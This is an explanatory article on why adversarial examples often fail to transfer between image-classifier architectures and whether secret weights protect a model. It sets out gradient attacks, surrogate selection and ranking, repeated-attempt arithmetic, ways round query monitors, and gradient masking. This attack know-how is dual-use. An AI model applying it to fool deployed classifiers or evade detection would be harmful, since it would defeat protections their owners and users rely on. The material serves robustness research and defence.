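# Why adversarial examples often fail to transfer between neural network architectures, and whether keeping weights secret protects a model

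## How gradient attacks work and what it means for them to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In images, the change is usually too faint to see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested several neural networks and found such a change for every image they tried. A fairly large share of the altered images also misled other networks, which they had trained separately with a different number of layers or on different pictures. Researchers call this transfer.

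Transfer matters because the most effective methods for making adversarial examples require the attacked model's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. If the owner keeps the weights secret, an attacker can still compute an adversarial example on another network and try it on the secret one. This often fails when the two networks have different designs. Researchers disagree about whether that makes secrecy a protection worth relying on.

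### Losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 of them. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

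The loss measures how far that answer is from the correct label. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how the loss would change if each weight rose a little, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for each pixel value, showing whether the loss rises or falls as that value increases, and how steeply. Anyone who has the weights can compute it exactly and quickly.

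*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation of why invisible changes are enough to fool a model. Suppose a model adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If the attacker shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by ε·m·n. With 150,528 values between 0 and 1, weights of size 0.01 and a shift of 8/255, the total changes by about 47, though no value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the total because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

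To see what transfer requires, suppose a second linear model has weights of the same size as the toy model's, but possibly with different signs. If the signs match on every pixel, the same perturbation moves the second model's total by 47 too. If they match on 55% of pixels, the other 45% cancel most of the effect, and the total moves by only 4.7. At 50%, it does not move. For real networks, researchers measure this kind of agreement as gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between two models' loss gradients at the same image. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

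### FGSM, PGD and the C&W attack

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any one pixel value. Without a limit, the attacker could substitute a different picture. A budget of 8/255 allows every pixel value to change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) used a budget of 8/255, while *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, used 16/255. Figures at the two budgets are not comparable because a larger ε generally means more transfer.

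The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y its true label and θ the model's weights. The sign function keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive, negative or zero. The step raises the loss for the true label, which may lead the model to score another class higher.

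The gradient at the clean image is a reliable guide only to its near surroundings. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Their method now goes by the name I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

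The step size is α. The projection Π returns any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value. At a budget of 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of 1/255 each. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) added random starts. Their PGD begins at a random point within the budget instead of at the clean image, and can run again from other points. They tried 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerns the model whose gradients the attacker has and implies nothing about a second model.

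Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label, replaces y with it, and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that label. A common choice is the class to which the network gives the lowest probability.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, approached the problem from the other end. Their method, the C&W attack, looks for the smallest change that still produces the chosen error. In its best-known form it minimises

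‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change and the first term its squared size. The function f is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the chosen one, and reaches zero when the chosen class draws level. The constant c sets how much an error is worth in terms of distortion, and a binary search looks for the smallest c that still yields one. A result of this kind tends to sit just past the attacked network's decision boundary, the border between two labels, and there is no particular reason why it should also lie past another network's. Carlini and Wagner built in a remedy, a setting that makes the chosen class lead by a margin, and they used such high-confidence examples when they wanted them to carry over to a second network.

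### What secrecy withholds

The attacker computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, sometimes called the source model, to fool a target model. In a white-box attack, the two are the same network, and the attacker has its architecture and weights.

An attacker without the weights can try a query attack, sending many inputs to the target and using its answers, either full scores or just the winning label, to guide the search for an adversarial example. Or the attacker can try a transfer attack, computing the example on a surrogate model and then presenting it to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) defines transfer attacks strictly, allowing no queries to the target while the attacker is building the example. Many papers call both kinds "black-box", and *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman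 and colleagues, 2019) describes black-box attackers as having access to the target's predictions. The distinction matters here because a defender can allow or refuse queries whether or not the weights are secret.

Keeping the weights secret denies an attacker the gradient ∇ₓL at the target's own θ, which the formulas above use, and prevents the attacker from checking privately whether an example works. The attacker can still use public models, some of which may share the target's architecture, or train more on public image collections. If the target is in service, the attacker can also use its answers. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, an attacker who trains a surrogate on independent data depends partly on luck, whereas one who trains it to imitate the target's answers can raise the transfer rate by putting in more effort.

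### The network designs

Transfer experiments use a fairly small set of architectures. Most are convolutional, meaning their layers slide small filters across the image and record where each pattern occurs. AlexNet (2012) is the oldest in regular use and has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. VGG (2014) is deeper and very uniform, usually with 16 or 19 layers, and its filters are only three pixels wide. GoogLeNet (2014) was the first of the Inception family, whose modules run filters of several sizes in parallel and join the results.

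ResNet (2015) introduced skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and make very deep networks trainable. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the number of layers. In a DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block. SqueezeNet matches AlexNet's accuracy with about one-fiftieth of the parameters, mainly by using many filters a single pixel wide. Vision transformers differ most from these networks. They cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on.

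### Counting transfer

Papers measure transfer in two ways. Accuracy after attack is the share of attacked images that the target model still classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the target. A stronger attack therefore gives a lower accuracy or a higher success rate. Huang and colleagues report accuracy after attack over 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

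Papers calculate success rates with different denominators, which makes their results hard to compare. Wang and colleagues divide by all adversarial examples. Mamede and colleagues count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, so that errors it would have made anyway are not counted as successes. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count only examples that fooled the surrogate, although their glossary defines the rate as the share of images that the target misclassifies. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) counts only examples that fooled the surrogate and whose clean versions both models classified correctly. Without these conditions, the paper argues, the rate also reflects the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate, which makes it hard to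 compare settings. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) reports a similar conditional rate alongside the target's plain accuracy, which is probably the most useful practice.

In a hypothetical test, an attacker uses a surrogate model to alter 1,000 images, then shows them to a target model. The attack works on the surrogate for a given image if the surrogate labels the clean version correctly and the altered version wrongly.

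| Target on the clean image | Attack on the surrogate | Images | Target wrong after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Worked | 600 | 120 |
| Right | Did not work | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong | Worked | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Did not work | 160 | 160 |

The same 1,000 images then support five different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | 660 / 1,000 | 66% |
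| Success rate, all images | 340 / 1,000 | 34% |
| Success rate, target right beforehand | 140 / 800 | 17.5% |
| Success rate, attack worked on surrogate | 160 / 640 | 25% |
| Success rate, both conditions | 120 / 600 | 20% |

The highest success rate is nearly double the lowest, and 20 of its 34 points are mistakes that the target was already making.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) transferred examples between two Inception v3 networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. With an iterative targeted attack, the target network misclassified 13% of the examples that had fooled the surrogate, but 32% when all images were counted. The second figure is higher because it includes the images the network gets wrong without any attack, which are about 22% of the total. The attack adds roughly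 10 points, which is 13% of the other 78%. For the one-step FGSM attack, the two figures were 56% and 52%. FGSM therefore transferred more than four times as well as the iterative attack by the first measure, and about 1.6 times as well by the second.

Every such figure also depends on the choice of surrogates. Mamede and colleagues tested 60 detectors of manipulated faces against one another. Averaged over surrogates, the success rate was 7.21% with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and 19.52% with a variant of C&W. The rate rose to 64.48% when they counted an image as a success if any surrogate's example from either attack fooled the target. This count excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. It is an upper bound, because an attacker who cannot see the target's answers does not know which surrogate to pick, and guessing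 is hard. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. Among examples that fooled at least one target, the outcome was the same for both surrogates in just 27% of untargeted cases and 14% of targeted ones.

Huang and colleagues computed a C&W attack on a ResNet using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The attack cut the ResNet's accuracy to 7.3% but left a DenseNet's at 84.4%. The dispute over secrecy starts from results like this, which give owners some reason to see unpublished weights as an easy and effective defence. The experiment tested only one surrogate model, the ResNet, with an attack that was not designed to transfer and was not guided by queries to the DenseNet. It therefore leaves open whether hiding a model's weights keeps it safe, even if gradient attacks seldom transfer between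 architectures.

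## The view that secret weights are a real barrier

An attacker who has a network's weights can privately test an altered picture on an identical copy and keep adjusting it until the copy mislabels it. Without the weights, the attacker can test the picture only on a surrogate network, and won't know whether it fools the target until the actual attack. The case for secrecy rests on this difference. It requires only that transfer be uncertain, not impossible, because many attackers cannot risk a failed attempt.

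Ziv Katzir and Yuval Elovici of Ben-Gurion University argued for this view in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* They wrote that earlier studies had found that around 30–70% of adversarial examples fool a second model, which made transfer look like a serious danger. They objected that this rate describes a large batch, while an attacker with one picture and one attempt needs to know whether that picture will work.

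### The cost of failure

One of Katzir and Elovici's examples is a person who wants to cross an airport without being identified by its face recognition system. They do not know which system the airport uses, so they change their appearance until a surrogate system fails to recognise them, and hope that the airport's will fail too. Katzir and Elovici argue that even an 80% chance of transfer is unacceptable here, since it leaves a 20% chance of detection. Their other example is state-sponsored espionage, which can take years to prepare. The people running these operations want to hide their identity and reuse their tools. A failed attempt could expose both, so they are likely to abandon any method that cannot reliably prevent this.

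Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the stakes. If success is worth G to the attacker, failure costs C, and the example transfers with probability p, an attempt pays on average only when

p · G > (1 − p) · C

If an attack has a probability p = 0.8 of succeeding, it is worth trying as long as the loss from failure is no more than four times the gain from success. At p = 0.2, the loss can be no more than a quarter of the gain. A fugitive who risks prison to catch one flight is probably outside both limits, while a spammer who risks a free account is probably within them.

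The airport is a weaker example than it seems, because even with the weights, the person there could not be certain that the attack would work. In slides from a talk on attacking classifiers, Mathis Hammel showed an altered picture of a stop sign that a network classified as a 50 speed limit sign with 99.9% confidence. Given a smartphone photo of the same picture, the network classified it as a stop sign again. Hammel concluded that such attacks need both the weights and control over the exact pixels. Someone standing in front of a camera lacks that control, unlike someone who uploads a file.

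### Why the outcome is hard to predict

Katzir and Elovici argue that whether an adversarial example transfers depends only on where the target's decision boundaries lie relative to the original image and the altered one. Let x be an image that both networks classify correctly and x′ its altered version. If x′ fools the surrogate f_S, then f_S(x) ≠ f_S(x′), so one of the surrogate's decision boundaries separates x from x′. The example transfers to the target f_T if and only if f_T(x) ≠ f_T(x′), which means that one of the target's boundaries separates them too.

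This mostly restates the definitions, but it clarifies what an attacker has to find out. Other researchers had doubted that similar boundaries explain transfer, partly because similarity is symmetrical but the transfer rate changes when the surrogate and target swap roles. Katzir and Elovici avoid this problem by considering one example at a time. A general similarity between the networks makes transfer more likely, but it does not determine whether a particular x′ transfers.

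People who hold this view think the position of the boundary between two classes depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and chance. Chance plays a part because training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit the data. Images have so many dimensions that even a large training set leaves most of the space empty, and in those regions the boundary depends largely on the random start. An attacker may know the data and the algorithm, but in practice can't tell how the random start turned out without seeing the weights.

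### The experiments

To test this, Katzir and Elovici gave a simulated attacker everything except the weights. They trained a surrogate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then 100 targets with the same architecture, data and algorithm but different initial weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images and tried all 100,000 on every target. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets and made only 2% give the same wrong label as the surrogate, which the paper calls targeted transfer.

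The success rate depended far more on the original image than on the particular change the attacker made to it. Its standard deviation averaged 0.02 among the 100 examples made from one image, compared with 0.18 across all the examples. A few images transferred well, and most transferred rarely or almost never.

The second experiment used CIFAR-10 and 101 copies of VGG-19, one of which was the surrogate. The average transfer rate rose to 36% for untargeted attacks and 23% for targeted ones. The standard deviation was 0.19 within an image and 0.45 overall. Different perturbations of the same image often fooled different sets of targets, so an attacker who had found a promising image could not be sure which perturbation to use.

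The third experiment compared two surrogates with different random starts, which seldom agreed on the examples that fooled any target. Katzir and Elovici take this as evidence that rehearsing an attack in a laboratory is of little use. Across all examples, however, the outcomes matched in 80% of untargeted cases and 82% of targeted ones, largely because many examples fooled no target. Leaving those examples out is questionable, because an attacker who fears failure also benefits from learning which examples will probably fail.

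The last experiment used MNIST again but replaced the target networks with random forests, which combine many decision trees. The same kind of examples fooled 74% of the forests on average, so a very different model is not necessarily a safer one. An example's success against the networks was a poor guide to its success against the forests, with a correlation of only 0.24.

A difference in weights alone can also sharply reduce transfer between networks that classify photographs. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) used PGD to create adversarial examples against one ResNet-50 and tested them on another trained on the same ImageNet data. The examples fooled the first network 98% of the time and the second only about 20%. The perturbation budget was very small (1/255), and a larger one would probably have narrowed the gap.

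### How real attackers behave

Supporters of secrecy can also point out that criminals seem to make little use of gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

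They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Another of their cases is Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, and few events reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful. The filter doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker learns little about what went wrong.

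Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that attack research routinely assumes access that real attackers would struggle to get. They criticise a paper in which a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the system that monitors patient records for improper use. They point out that hospital IT staff would normally run such a system and that a request for access would itself look suspicious. They also describe a 2018 criminal case in China that involved no gradients. Two fraudsters used high-definition photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike images of other people, fed them to a face recognition system through a modified phone, and issued fake tax invoices.

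*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes a similar view of network intrusion detection systems, which look for malicious traffic. It argues that outsiders have neither the systems' gradients nor a convenient way to query them, and that the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malicious intent, which left it unclear who would use such attacks to do harm.

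This evidence is incomplete because an incident database contains only what people notice and report, and a successful attack with an invisible perturbation is easy to miss. Apruzzese and colleagues say of the claim in their title that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

It is also weak evidence for secrecy in particular. Attackers may avoid gradients because they lack the weights, or because blurring a logo is easier and works. In the second case, secrecy has not stopped them. Attackers can also search for a good perturbation without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best.

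The evidence does support a more modest argument. Attackers tend to choose the easiest route to their goal, so a defence can be worthwhile even if it only makes one route harder. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. PubDef, a training method that protects a model against attacks transferred from public surrogate models, is based on the same reasoning.

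### Choosing examples that transfer

Katzir and Elovici's low transfer rates are partly due to the attack they used, a variant of HopSkipJump. It starts with the image to be disguised and a second image that the surrogate puts in another class. A binary search between the two finds a point on the surrogate's decision boundary, where its label changes. The attack then takes a small step away from the boundary and searches again, repeating this to find a boundary point closer to the original image. The resulting images lie just across the surrogate's boundary, like those of a basic C&W attack, so they often fail on another network.

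Attackers who want transfer instead push the example well past the boundary, as Carlini and Wagner did with their high-confidence setting. Cruder attacks can also help, since one-step FGSM transferred far better than the iterative attack in tests by Kurakin and colleagues. The 8% average on MNIST is therefore probably closer to a worst case for the attacker than to a typical result.

The variance figures also weaken the claim that transfer is unpredictable. If outcomes depend mainly on the starting image, an attacker who can choose the image can look for one that transfers well. On CIFAR-10, the success rates have a mean of 0.36 and a reported standard deviation of 0.45. The largest possible standard deviation for that mean is 0.48, which occurs only when every example fools either all the targets or none. Taken at face value, the reported figure means that most examples fooled nearly all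 of the 100 targets or hardly any, although the paper also reports that perfect transfer was extremely rare.

Levy and colleagues, who include Elovici, developed a way to find the promising examples without touching the target. The attacker makes examples on one surrogate and then shows them to several others. Each example x′ gets the score

S(x′) = (1/m) · Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ(y | x′))

where m is the number of extra surrogates and pⱼ(y | x′) is the probability that surrogate j gives to the true label y. A high score means that the example misleads the extra surrogates on average. Averaging reduces the effect of any one network's random start, which was the main source of disagreement in Katzir and Elovici's third experiment.

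The researchers used three extra surrogates and, with one exception for vision transformers, gave them different architectures from the target's. They excluded images that were already misclassified without an attack. These are the success rates for PGD examples made on a ResNet-18 and tried on a DenseNet-121, with a budget of 1/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the rest:

| Images | All examples | Top-ranked 20% | Top-ranked 10% | Top-ranked 5% |
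|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35.5% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 44.5% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.4% | 57.0% | 68.5% | 78.8% |
| Road signs | 2.6% | 13.0% | 23.7% | 42.1% |

For ImageNet, this changes when an attack is worth attempting. At a 35.5% success rate, the attacker's loss from failure must be less than about half the gain from success, while at 99% it can be up to 99 times the gain. So few of the road-sign examples transferred that even a perfect ranking would have reached only 52.6% in the top 5%. Levy and colleagues suspect that the small dataset made the surrogates too unlike the target.

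Ranking helps most when the attacker can choose the image. A malware author with many programs can pick the one that is easiest to disguise, but someone who wants to alter a particular patient's scan has to use that scan. To test the single-image case, Levy and colleagues made 27 perturbations of each image and picked the best-ranked one. The success rate improved only modestly in many cases, as expected from the small variation within images in the MNIST experiment. The person at the airport is also limited to one face, so Katzir and Elovici's argument is stronger there than it is for attackers with many images to choose from.

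The choice of surrogate matters as well. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, found that an attacker who picks one at random may do far worse than with a query attack. Their selection method finds a better surrogate, but it requires a few preliminary queries to the target.

### Trying more than once

Many attackers can survive failure and need only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

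1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.2 of succeeding, an attacker who can make n = 10 attempts has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who must succeed the first time has only a 20% chance. The same secret weights therefore protect much better against an attacker who gets only one attempt.

But real attempts are not independent. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) distinguishes "fragile" images from "hard" ones, and ten perturbations of a hard image may all fail for the same reason. The table shows three hypothetical cases, each with an average transfer rate of 20%. It assumes that the attacker picks images at random and that nothing else links the attempts.

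| How transfer varies between images | Ten attempts on one image | One attempt on each of ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Every image transfers 20% of the time | 89% | 89% |
| A quarter transfer 65% of the time, the rest 5% | 55% | 89% |
| A fifth always transfer, the rest never | 20% | 89% |

Using different images solves only part of the problem, because all ten examples may come from the same unsuitable surrogate. Suppose examples made on half the available surrogates transfer to the target 40% of the time, and examples made on the other half never do. The average is still 20%, but an attacker who makes all ten examples on one randomly chosen surrogate has only about a 50% chance of any success. Using several surrogates would improve the attacker's odds of at least one success.

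Failed attempts can also get an attacker's account restricted. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) used Meta's published rules to estimate the cost of failure for someone uploading forbidden pictures. Meta restricts an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. If every blocked picture counts as a violation, an attacker can make seven attempts before the first restriction takes effect. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 79%. The attacker can also continue by buying more accounts.

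Defenders can make query attacks harder. Eykholt and colleagues argue that AI systems should be as strict as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. They tested a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm when it nearly matches one of them. The monitor caught 76 of 100 runs of a query attack on an ordinary ResNet-18 before the attack succeeded. An attacker can hide by mixing in harmless queries, but this takes extra time and possibly money. A monitor of this kind would probably catch an attacker who submits ten versions of one face, but it could easily miss one who submits ten different pictures, each altered once.

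## The view that secret weights are not a defence

Hiding a network's weights makes its weak spots harder to find but doesn't remove them, and an attacker can train a similar network and look for them there. In *Adversarial Transferability and the Death of Security-by-Obscurity in the Age of AI*, Brodt (2021) therefore told security managers that obscurity is "meaningless" as protection for AI systems. Brodt wrote that malware adjusted to evade one detector has a 30–70% chance of evading another, the same range that Katzir and Elovici considered of little use to an attacker with one attempt.

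The more serious argument against secrecy rests on a rule from cryptography and on past defences that hid a weakness without fixing it, and it does not depend on that number.

### Whether weights can serve as a key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Another requires that the correspondents be able to change the key whenever they like.

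These demands are reasonable because a key is small and random. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. If it leaks, its owner can easily generate another, and knowing the old key does not help an attacker find the new one. A nearly correct key does not help either, since a good cipher produces gibberish when a single bit of the key is wrong.

In a classifier, the architecture and training method correspond to the cipher, so the weights are the obvious candidate for the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets two conditions for any secret that a defence relies on. The owner must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. A system may draw fresh random numbers for each input, but it may not rely on a fixed random vector added to every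 output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Weights are hard to replace, partly because new training data can take years to collect. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, cite a set of 10,015 skin-lesion images that took 20 years to collect. An owner can retrain on the old images using only more computing time, but the new network will tend to share the old one's weaknesses. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, argue that networks which differ only in their random start, or in the order of their training images, tend to converge, so attacks transfer readily between them. Shan and colleagues attacked leaked networks on four image tasks and succeeded 97.2% of the time on average. Against the replacement networks, the attacks still succeeded 86.6% of the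 time when no filter screened the inputs, even though the researchers had added different extra images to each version's training data to make the versions differ.

Transfer was much lower between Katzir and Elovici's copies of VGG-19 and between Levy and colleagues' two ResNet-50s, but those attacks either stopped near the surrogate's decision boundary or had a very small budget. Plain retraining therefore seems to work like changing a key only against fairly weak attacks. Ding and colleagues have since found a better way to make replacement models differ.

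Weights also fall short on the second condition, because each output from a deployed network reveals a little about them. An attacker may not need the weights at all, since a surrogate that shares none of them can still produce examples that fool the target. This differs from a cipher, where even a nearly correct key is useless.

Some researchers accepted this argument and tried to give networks a separate key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a secret transformation and assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and training data and can see the classifier's outputs. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds a different polynomial function into each network so that examples made on one should fail on another, but it acknowledges that someone with access to a particular system can still attack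 it through its inputs and outputs. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key controls how the system alters each image before classifying it. The key is small, but changing it means retraining the model, which a separate key is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Gradient masking

Much of the distrust of secrecy comes from experience with gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

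For example, multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the new classifier gives the same labels and every adversarial example for the old one still works. Suppose the true class leads the runner-up by 5 logits in the old classifier. The runner-up's probability is then e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the true class's. In the new classifier the lead is 500 logits, and the ratio is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the runner-up's probability to zero and the true class's to one. The loss is then zero, and so is its gradient at every pixel. FGSM therefore adds ε · sign(0) = 0 to each pixel and returns the original image. Anyone who tested the classifier only with FGSM would conclude that it was very robust.

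Defensive distillation, a well-known defence, had almost the same flaw. It trains a second network on the probabilities a first network outputs, dividing the logits by a temperature T during training but not afterwards. Carlini and Wagner found that with T = 100 the average combined size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, and that most gradients rounded to zero. In the original tests on MNIST, an attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which compares logits directly and so avoids the rounding, succeeded every time. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by computing high-confidence examples on an ordinary network and testing them on the distilled one. At a high enough confidence setting, all of them transferred.

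*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand attackers who had the weights. Seven relied on masking. Some contained a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. Others behaved randomly, or passed the image through a computation so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. For a rounding step, the researchers ran the network normally but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They defeated six of these defences completely and the seventh partially.

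One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. Combined with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, the defence kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack at a budget of about 8/255. Adversarial examples computed on a different adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 67%. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and use a transfer attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any transfer attack, and the designers' attack was evidently a poor one. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence using a smooth approximation of the encoding, accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

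Hiding weights, like masking gradients, keeps ∇ₓL from the attacker without moving the decision boundary. Transferred examples showed that networks with masked gradients were still vulnerable, so opponents of secrecy expect them to show the same of secret networks. The parallel is incomplete because an attacker who has a masked network's weights can recover a usable gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did, while an attacker without the weights must rely on transfer or queries.

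### Testing with the weights disclosed

Because of this history, researchers normally give a simulated attacker the weights. A single successful attack refutes a defence, while a failed one may only mean that the attack was badly designed. Carlini and colleagues add that random testing is unlikely to find rare faults. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker with good gradients can use them to search for it. They also ask for adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence, and for a transfer attack as a check on the white-box one.

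Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking, including transfer attacks that beat white-box attacks, one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, and attacks that don't succeed more often when allowed larger perturbations. Researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, so passing it is only weak evidence that a defence doesn't mask gradients.

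Recent work shows that the norm has lasted and that people still fail to meet it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have broken more than 50 published defences. Public leaderboards responded by barring defences whose random or non-differentiable parts made them hard to evaluate. *Keep It Real* (2025) carefully tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One defence, Hyperprior, masked its gradients, and adaptive attacks broke it. Another, which rebuilds images more realistically, lost little accuracy. Attacks that used its true gradients were the most effective or close to it, as one would expect if its robustness did not come from masking.

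Masking can also arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), ballot-reading networks made predictions with such high confidence that their gradients rounded to zero, much as in defensive distillation, and the researchers had to change the loss function to attack them properly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, found no single procedure that handles every type of system. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same error in privacy research, where defences against the reconstruction of training images looked effective partly because researchers tested them with attacks that ignored how the defences worked.

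### Two networks trained on separate data

One experiment also supports this view by showing directly how little the weights can matter. As a baseline for a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) split the MNIST training images in half and trained an ordinary network on each half in the same way. They gave the simulated attacker the first network, computed C&W examples on it, and tried them on the second. The two networks shared no training images, yet 98% of the examples fooled the second one.

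The mean L2 distortion, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, was 5.1. An attacker who had a network's weights needed a distortion of only 2.05. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, these distortions would change each pixel by about 18% and 7% of its range, respectively.

Carlini and Wagner do not give the confidence setting for this baseline, but the extra distortion implies that they pushed the examples well past the first network's boundary. This setting, κ, is the margin by which the chosen class leads in logits. They had varied κ in their earlier paper, again with two MNIST networks each trained on half the data. The transfer rate rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off at nearly 100%.

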